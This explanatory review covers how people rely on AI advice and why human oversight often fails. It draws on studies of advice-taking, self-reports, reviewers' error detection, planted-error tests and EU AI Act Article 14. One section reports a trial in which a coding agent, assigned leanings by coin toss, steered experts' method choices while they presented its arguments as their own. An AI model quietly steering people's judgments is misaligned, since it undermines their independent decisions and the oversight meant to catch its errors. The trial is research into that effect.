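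At the end, participants also rated how comfortable they felt relying on generative AI for important tasks or decisions. Their answers did not help predict who had requested advice once the researchers accounted for the other ratings. None of the general attitude ratings was significantly related to how much of the advice people used. Participants who said they used generative AI more often relied on the advice more, but the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation.

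Another problem with trust ratings taken after a task is that using an aid can change how much people trust it. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. If the people who trust a program most also use it most, a manager can't tell whether their trust caused the use or resulted from it.

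### Confidence and checking

Colombatto and colleagues also tested whether people checked the advice. They removed an important step from each AI plan without telling the participants. Of the plans written with advice, 15% included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans written without advice. Neither confidence in the AI nor self-confidence predicted who included the step.

The advice was quite useful, since plans written with it covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. People seem to have gained a lot of detail from the AI and added little of their own, even where it had left out a step. But people chose whether to see the advice, so those who declined it may have been better planners to begin with. GPT-4 also did both the planning and the scoring, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact percentages.

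The researchers suggest that people who declined advice could judge to some extent how complete their plans were, and that the AI's output disrupted this judgment. Their evidence for the first claim is weak. Among those who declined, plans covered about two percentage points more of the model answer for each standard deviation of self-confidence, but the confidence interval ran from roughly −2 to 6. Among those who took the advice, more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans. They may have edited the AI's long text more heavily, in which case greater confidence would have gone with lower reliance but also worse results.

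The experiment involved event plans, not numerical estimates. The questions were about confidence rather than how much advice people expected to use, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately people predict their own reliance. It does suggest that a questionnaire can predict who will consult an aid without predicting who will question its answer.

### Judging the influence afterwards

A person can tell how much an aid affected her answer only if she knows what she would have answered without it. In the standard experiment, she makes an estimate before seeing the advice, so she can compare it with her final answer. When software shows its suggestion from the start, she has no earlier estimate to compare, so she may not know how much the suggestion changed her answers even if she remembers every number she entered.

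The dot experiment tested people's awareness of this influence. Each participant worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each, in an order that varied between participants. On every trial, participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so the researchers could detect whether earlier trials had changed how participants saw the dots. The accurate algorithm always gave the true percentage. The biased one was about 25 points too high on average. The noisy one made errors as large as the biased one's, but in both directions.

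| Algorithm | Average bias of people's own estimates (percentage points) | Average error of people's own estimates (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Accurate | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| Biased | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| Noisy | 1.2 | 14.4 |

In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants' own estimates became more accurate with the accurate algorithm and shifted upwards with the biased one. When asked how much each algorithm had influenced their responses, participants rated the accurate one's influence 0.57 standard deviations higher than the biased one's. But the measured influence of the two was almost identical (P = 0.90 for the difference). The confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, so the similarity isn't just due to too little data.

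The two algorithms' measured influence was equal only because the researchers measured it differently for each. For the biased algorithm, they measured how much more biased people became, and for the accurate one, how much more accurate, then put both changes on a common scale. If they had measured only the size of people's errors, the accurate algorithm would have had more influence, as participants reported. The researchers' choice is defensible because a biased algorithm should be expected to produce bias, but participants could not have known that "influence" was defined this way.

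They may also have been thinking of the weight they gave the algorithm in the joint answer. They decided that weight on each trial, and it was the most obvious way the algorithm influenced a response. If they gave the accurate algorithm more weight, their reports could have been right about those decisions and wrong only about the slower drift in their own estimates. The drift was also hard to notice, because an average shift of two points is easily lost among errors of about 15.

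Glickman and Sharot conclude that participants underestimated the biased algorithm's effect. The comparison can't quite establish that, because a rating of influence doesn't translate into percentage points. People might instead have overestimated the accurate algorithm's effect. Either way, a researcher who relied on the ratings would have judged the biased algorithm less influential than the accurate one, although their measured effects were equal. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials. Their estimates were about five points too high on average, and the bias grew by roughly a point per block.

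### Experts who gave the agent's reasons as their own

The participants in the dot experiment had no expertise to protect them from over-reliance. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent may do the work but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported the trial behind this work in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data whether one thing causes another) used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They had to judge whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, and whether to extend or end the programme.

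The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, and each had two defensible options. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants didn't know about the coin toss.

These choices of method had no correct answer, so weight of advice and over-reliance are not defined for them. The agent's influence can still be measured, because the coin tosses mean that participants would have agreed with it about half the time if it had no effect. They agreed 86% of the time. If participants followed the agent on some choices and made the rest independently, they followed it on 72% of them, because half of the remaining 28% would match by chance.

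Some participants had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, they switched 60% of the time when the agent opposed them and 6% when it agreed. An expert's stated opinion was therefore a poor guide to her final choice when the agent opposed it.

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

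An analyst who finds an argument convincing can reasonably call the conclusion hers, and people asked to justify a choice normally give reasons without naming whoever suggested them, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as self-deception. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would probably have chosen the other option and given the reasons for that. Their reasons may therefore be good arguments for the choice without explaining why they made it.

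Researchers who study language models make the same distinction about models' explanations of their own answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The analysts' accounts were often plausible without being faithful. Someone reading only the justifications could tell whether the method was defensible but not how much of it the agent had decided.

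More seriously, self-reports may not identify which people an aid has influenced more. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, says that the agent influenced participants who considered the recommendation their own about as much as those who credited the agent. Mediafax reports that people who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the rest. With only 50 participants, either comparison could miss a moderate difference.

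An analyst could also reject the agent's advice about the final recommendation, follow her own calculation, and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier suggestions favoured. The agent favoured one of the final recommendations at random, and this had less effect. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts supported extending the programme when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't, a difference that could have been due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The choice of method affects the estimated gain in productivity, which participants compared with a threshold for extending the programme.

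The researchers made the agents' leanings strong so that they could measure the effect. Ordinary agents may have less influence, so the 86% is not an estimate of how often experts defer at work. The mismatch between the agents' influence and people's accounts of it is more likely to carry over to ordinary agents, because a weaker leaning would be no easier to notice.

### What a rating says about one person

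People's ratings of their own reliance can correlate with their behaviour and still predict an individual's behaviour poorly. If the ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with measured weight of advice, they would account for only 18% of the variation between people in that measure (0.425² ≈ 0.18).

Suppose the average weight is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Without the ratings, a manager's best guess for anyone would be 0.4, with a typical miss of 0.3. If a person's rating is one standard deviation above average, his best guess for her rises to 0.53, but his typical miss falls only to 0.27. If both measures follow bell curves, about 36 of every 100 people who report below-average reliance will rely on the aid more than average.

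A correlation between stated and actual reliance also doesn't show whether people know how much they rely on advice. If everyone's true weight on the advice were 0.3 higher than they claimed, the correlation would be the same. A manager who went by people's claims could rank them roughly by reliance and still badly underestimate how much they all relied on the advice.

Averages over many people are more informative because the individual errors partly cancel. Suppose two groups of 100 people differ in average rating by one standard deviation of individual ratings. The predicted difference in their average weights is about 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.04, so a real difference of that size would usually show up. A company could use ratings this way to compare two versions of a screen, particularly if it assigned staff to them at random.

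That works only if ratings relate to behaviour in the same way in both groups. This condition failed in the dot experiment, where average ratings differed between algorithms that had the same measured influence. Asking more people would only have made the misleading difference look more certain. Ratings are safer for comparing groups that use the same aid on the same task, though the company would still need to measure weight of advice for some of the staff first to check that the ratings track it. Even without that check, people's comments can suggest what to investigate, such as a kind of photograph on which they say they always ignore the program.

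Self-reports can't establish that a particular person checked a particular figure. Suppose 30% of staff check a suggested number and all of them say so, but 60% of those who don't check also say they did, perhaps because they glanced at it and it looked right. When someone says she checked, the probability that she did rises from 30% to only 42%. Her final answer won't show whether she checked either, because she could have entered the program's number with or without a recount.

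## What this implies for human oversight

Organisations often rely on a reviewer to guard against a faulty aid because she has the power to override it, even though they can't easily tell whether she has checked the number it suggested. Relying on her assumes that she forms her own view independently of the aid, can tell when the aid is wrong, overrides it in those cases, and gives a better answer than the one she replaced.

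The safeguard works only if all four conditions hold. If each held 80% of the time, given that the ones before it had held, the reviewer would correct only 41% of the aid's errors. She might also make some good suggestions worse.

### Forming a view of one's own

Public offices often use software that shows its assessment first and then asks an official to confirm or modify it, so the official may never state an independent view. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether it would help to have people make their own judgment before seeing the software's. In their first experiment, 150 participants from Spain read three criminal cases, each with witness statements that pointed to innocence or to guilt, and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave a rating that agreed with the statements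 in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the system's rating agreed with the witness statements, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But after the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43% of them gave the right answer when they had to confirm or modify it.

| Answer with the wrong rating on screen | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the rating first (76 people) |
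| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 43% | 34% |
| Medium | 43% | 46% |
| Same as the wrong rating | 14% | 20% |

Most people who went wrong chose "medium" rather than the system's rating. Compromise often improves a numerical estimate, but here it weakened a judgement that the evidence supported. Counting only the people who adopted the wrong rating would have missed most of the errors. Some of the drop may have another cause, because no group answered twice without the system.

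The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which had a wrong rating. Judging first again protected people's own judgements. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who hadn't yet seen the wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had. With the wrong ratings on screen, the order made almost no difference, as 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the others got all three cases right.

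People can form their own view if the software asks for it before showing advice, but many then abandon it. The best argument for asking first is that the original answer stays on record even when the reviewer abandons it. An organisation could then have someone else review every case where that answer differs greatly from the software's. Agudo and colleagues propose something similar, with an outside auditor or a committee examining the disagreements.

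### Telling when the aid is wrong

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied reviewers of numerical forecasts. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, about half of them students at the technical university ETH Zurich, estimated American high school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each test-taker, such as the family's economic status and favourite school subject.

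Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to receive point estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected estimates so that the two never differed by more than 2 percentiles. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer. The other 184 saw it already filled in and could change it freely. This second group got the source they hadn't chosen 40% of the time.

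The reviewers who could make changes did so for 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. But they were less likely to change the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova classed an error as large if it was at least 26 percentiles, which put the estimate in the worst quarter. Reviewers changed 60% of the estimates with large errors and 64% of the rest. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and by 11.3 if it was smaller.

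Reviewers had little chance of succeeding at this task, even though the result looks like a serious failure of oversight. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned any student's true rank. A large error probably meant that a student had done surprisingly well or badly given their profile, which nobody could have predicted from those facts. Reviewers also tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, and those have the most room to be badly wrong. The experiment is good evidence that people can't catch errors that show no visible sign. It is weaker evidence about faults that a person could see, such as a counting program that includes reflections in a shop window.

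Human oversight is easiest to justify where reviewers know something that the aid doesn't. That was probably true of the planners in Fildes and colleagues' study when they made large changes to sales forecasts. An organisation that relies on its reviewers should be able to name what they know that the aid doesn't. Letting reviewers see the evidence may not be enough, since participants in Bogert and colleagues' study could see the crowd in the photograph but seemed unable to reject a doubled count when the crowd was hard to count.

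### Overriding the aid and improving the result

A reviewer who suspects an error may still let it pass, because she is short of time or fears being blamed if she overrides the system and is wrong. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Only 18% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend, so the officials may be accepting many wrong ratings. These two figures aren't enough to tell how many, because the system may rate most prisoners as low risk and be right about nearly all of them.

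Agudo and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for this premise, since 83% of participants declined to endorse the system's wrong rating in the third case. However, they had no manager and no queue of cases, and the witness statements plainly contradicted the system.

Sele and Chugunova's reviewers also overrode freely, and on average they made the forecasts worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when participants had to submit the estimate unchanged and 18.0 when they could change it, a small but statistically significant difference. If the errors follow a bell curve, changes of the same average size in random directions would have raised the average error to about 18.7. The reviewers' changes therefore seem to have contained some information, but too little to make up for the noise they added. This is a mild case of the loss of accuracy that Lehner and colleagues warned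 about when people are free to reject a good aid's suggestions. Participants who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in their answers, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

Average accuracy can be the wrong standard for a safeguard. A reviewer who slightly worsens hundreds of ordinary forecasts may be worth having if she can recognise a disaster coming and prevent it. This argument doesn't support human review in a task like Sele and Chugunova's, where reviewers corrected the largest errors least.

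### Control as a reason to use the aid

People may refuse to use an aid at all if they can't change its answers. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people more readily used an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova borrowed the forecasting task from that study and found a similar effect. Participants who couldn't make changes chose the model over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and being able to make them raised this by 7 percentage points.

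The two experiments gave participants different alternatives to the model, which matters for accuracy. Sele and Chugunova's participants chose between two equally good advisers, so choosing the model more often did not improve their accuracy, and their adjustments only reduced it. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants would otherwise have used their own forecasts. Suppose those forecasts are off by 20.4 percentiles on average, 3 more than the model's, and the freedom to adjust raises the error of aided forecasts from 17.4 to 18.0. A rise in uptake of a quarter, for example from 60% to 75%, would offset that increase.

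If control makes people more likely to use an aid, that can justify giving them control over a good one. It doesn't show that control makes a faulty aid safe, because more people would then be using it. Organisations may also want to keep a person involved so that someone can answer for the decision.

### Asking for an estimate first

Researchers have tried several ways of making the premises hold more often. The simplest is to ask for the person's own estimate before showing the aid's. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, included this arrangement in an experiment with 1,096 online workers. Each worker estimated, in steps of 10%, the risk that each of 50 defendants would break the terms of pretrial release. The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if not.

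Workers without advice scored 0.719 on average. Workers who made their own estimate, always saw an algorithm's estimate afterward, and could then revise theirs scored 0.770. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

Having reviewers make an estimate before they see the advice takes time on every case, and their estimates may not stay independent of it. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero. Workers without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than their usual ones. Workers who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped giving zeros, even in their first estimates. They had learned to answer as the algorithm would, like some participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' pilot study. A reviewer's first estimate is a weaker check on an aid she has learned to imitate.

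### Showing advice only when it should help

Noti and Chen also used 6,250 estimates by other people to train a second program to predict when the algorithm's estimate would be closer to the truth than a person's first estimate. The program based each prediction on the details of the case and both estimates. One group of workers saw the algorithm's estimate only when the program predicted it would be closer, which happened 37% of the time. The program's predictions were right in 74% of cases.

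| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

Selective advice did better than constant advice, though every score except the last looks modest next to a simple benchmark. Between 30% and 33% of the defendants in the researchers' data broke their terms, so someone who answered 30% every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 0.78 or 0.79.

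Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. If estimates above 30% count as high risk, workers with selective advice wrongly classed 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for workers with constant advice. But they wrongly classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low risk, compared with 42% for constant advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on which mistake a court most wants to avoid.

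Selective advice could also make a new fault in the algorithm harder to catch. Workers who saw advice only some of the time gave it much more weight, an average of about 0.8 compared with 0.32 when it always appeared. Stronger reliance is useful if the second program withholds bad advice. But that program was trained on the algorithm's past performance, so it could keep showing advice after the algorithm developed a new fault. The reviewer would see only part of the output and have less chance of noticing a pattern.

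### Showing less detail

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) ran a trial with 150 loan specialists, 149 of whom completed it. After some practice, each decided whether to approve 50 loan applications, in five sets of ten. In one set they had no help, and in another they saw an AI model's estimated probability that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they learned only whether this probability was above or below a threshold.

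| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI estimate | 68% |
| The probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

Less information helped because the specialists gave the model too little weight. A specialist who dislikes an application may reject it even when she sees an estimate of 55%. If she learns only that the estimate is above 50%, it could just as well be 95%, so she is more likely to approve the loan. The choice of threshold also mattered. With equal bonuses for correct approvals and correct refusals, a 50% threshold worked best, and the other two thresholds gave no clear gain over having no AI.

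This remedy is meant to reduce under-reliance. It suited the trial because the specialists had no useful information that the model lacked, and following the model every time would have produced 82% correct decisions. With a faulty model, it would make people accept more errors. It also hides how close the model was to the opposite answer, which a reviewer could have used to decide where to look more carefully.

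### Reminders, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions with 400 online participants in the United States. Participants answered two hard questions from a law school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars from photographs, one with 403 chickpeas and the other with 856 jellybeans. They answered each question without help, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers manipulated the advice so that the suggested counts ranged from far too low to far too high.

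One group saw the plain advice. Another also saw a sentence reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had generated with the least certainty. For the fourth, they removed the suggested answer, so on the jar questions participants had to do the last step of the calculation to find it.

The table shows how often people moved towards the advice on the jar questions. Advice counts as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. The table leaves out cases where the advice was close to that estimate.

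| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 91% | 85% |
| With a reminder to verify | 91% | 78% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 93% | 77% |
| With the final answer removed | 67% | 57% |

Removing the answer mostly replaced over-reliance with under-reliance. People followed bad advice 28 percentage points less often, but also followed good advice 24 points less often. When Bo and colleagues counted only moves of more than half the distance to the suggestion, this group followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. They also spent much longer on the advice than the others.

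Highlighting produced a similar trade-off by making people less likely to adopt the suggested count almost exactly, whether the advice was good or bad. They did so with 30% of good advice and 23% of bad advice, compared with 47% and 32% for the plain version. Adopting good advice less often didn't necessarily make people less accurate, because they could still choose a number between their own estimate and the suggested one.

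The one-sentence reminder had the best result, though only on the reasoning questions. There, it reduced how often participants followed bad advice from 56% to 44%. They followed good advice slightly more often, 71% compared with 66%, but that increase could be due to chance. On the jars, the reminder did not significantly improve participants' ability to tell good advice from bad. Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it.

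Across all four groups, the average error on the jars was about 46% before the advice and 47% after it. If people had always picked the closer of the two numbers, their own or the model's, their average error would have been 29%. None of the interventions helped people much in making that choice.

### A test with planted errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers choose between adopting and overriding a suggested range by planting errors among the aid's suggestions. In a hypothetical test, reviewers see 40 suggested ranges, 10 of them deliberately wrong. If they override 6 of the 10 wrong ranges and 6 of the 30 sound ones, they catch 60% of the errors and reject 20% of the sound suggestions.

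If 5% of the aid's real suggestions are wrong, 1,000 cases contain 50 wrong suggestions and 950 sound ones. If reviewers override 60% of the wrong suggestions and 20% of the sound ones, as they did in the test, they would make 30 warranted overrides and 190 unwarranted ones, and miss 20 errors. Only about one override in seven would be warranted, although the reviewers looked quite good in the test.

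The overall override rate, which is the easiest figure to collect, would reveal none of this. All three teams in this table overrode 30% of the suggestions in the test:

| Team | Wrong ranges overridden, of 10 | Sound ranges overridden, of 30 | Warranted overrides in 1,000 real cases | Unwarranted overrides in 1,000 real cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches every error | 10 | 2 | 50 | 63 |
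| Catches some errors | 6 | 6 | 30 | 190 |
| Overrides at random | 3 | 9 | 15 | 285 |

In real work, the team that overrides at random would have the highest override rate, at 30%, and the team that catches every error would have the lowest, at 11%. A manager who took frequent overrides as a sign of vigilance would therefore rate the random team as the most vigilant.

Whether 30 warranted overrides outweigh 190 unwarranted ones depends on how much each changes the error. Suppose the suggestions are crowd counts and the reviewer replaces any range she rejects with her own. If her midpoints have a root-mean-square error of 100 people, compared with 60 for the aid's sound suggestions, each unwarranted override adds 6,400 to the expected squared error. The warranted overrides would remove more error than the unwarranted ones add only if the wrong suggestions missed by more than about 225 people.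 If she instead moved only partway from the suggestion toward her own estimate, she would add less error to sound suggestions but keep part of every large error.

The organisers have to decide what counts as a wrong range. A miss alone isn't enough, since even well-calibrated ranges sometimes miss. Some planted ranges should be in the wrong place, and others should have a sensible midpoint but be far too narrow, to test whether reviewers notice false precision. The errors should also resemble those the aid really makes, because reviewers who spot a crowd estimate of minus 50 might still miss one that is 30% too high. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

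Forty ranges are too few for precise figures. If reviewers catch 6 errors out of 10, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%, and 6 unwarranted overrides out of 30 are compatible with a rate of 10% to 37%. The projection for 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 90 to 350 unwarranted overrides. The test does suggest that the reviewers have some ability to spot errors, since a team that overrode 12 of the 40 ranges at random would catch six or more of the errors only about one time in 40.

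### Testing again after months of use

A short test can also overstate how well reviewers will do later. A quarter of the ranges in the invented test are wrong, compared with the one in 20 that reviewers would meet in real work, so they have more reason to stay alert during the test. After months of mostly sound suggestions, they may check less. They may also get better at catching errors if they learn where the aid tends to fail.

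Researchers have rarely looked for such changes. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using the algorithm. They divide the overall effect of assistance into an immediate effect, which is the change when someone first gets help, and a habituation effect, which is the difference between people who have had help all along and people who are getting it for the first time at that point.

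If the reviewers' detection rate fell from 60% in the first week to 30% after six months, the number of errors they caught in 1,000 cases containing 50 errors would fall from 30 to 15. An organisation that tested them only in the first week would then expect them to catch twice as many errors as they did.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a "skilling effect", the difference between people who have just lost access to the algorithm and people who never had it. This matters for oversight because a reviewer needs her own skill to recognise a bad suggestion. To measure all these effects, they propose randomly assigning people to have the algorithm throughout, never to have it, or to start or stop using it at different times.

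An organisation could test its reviewers by spreading planted errors through their ordinary work. At a realistic rate of 5%, planting ten errors would take 200 cases, so the test would last weeks or months. Reviewers who know that errors are being planted may stay more alert. In that case the test is part of the safeguard, and its results would no longer hold if the organisation stopped planting errors.

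### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The Article emphasizes this last requirement for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

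Article 14 requires more than the power to override, but a reviewer who is well aware of automation bias may still be unable to tell which suggestions are wrong. Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify the advice comes closest to testing awareness, and it didn't clearly improve results on the numerical task. A provider could better show that oversight of its system is effective by planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them, though the Article doesn't prescribe such a test.

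The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, the amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for products covered by Annex I. Article 14 will therefore apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as many systems for employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Software that estimates the share of tumour cells for a pathologist would probably fall in the second group, and a program that forecasts a shop's sales would usually fall in neither.
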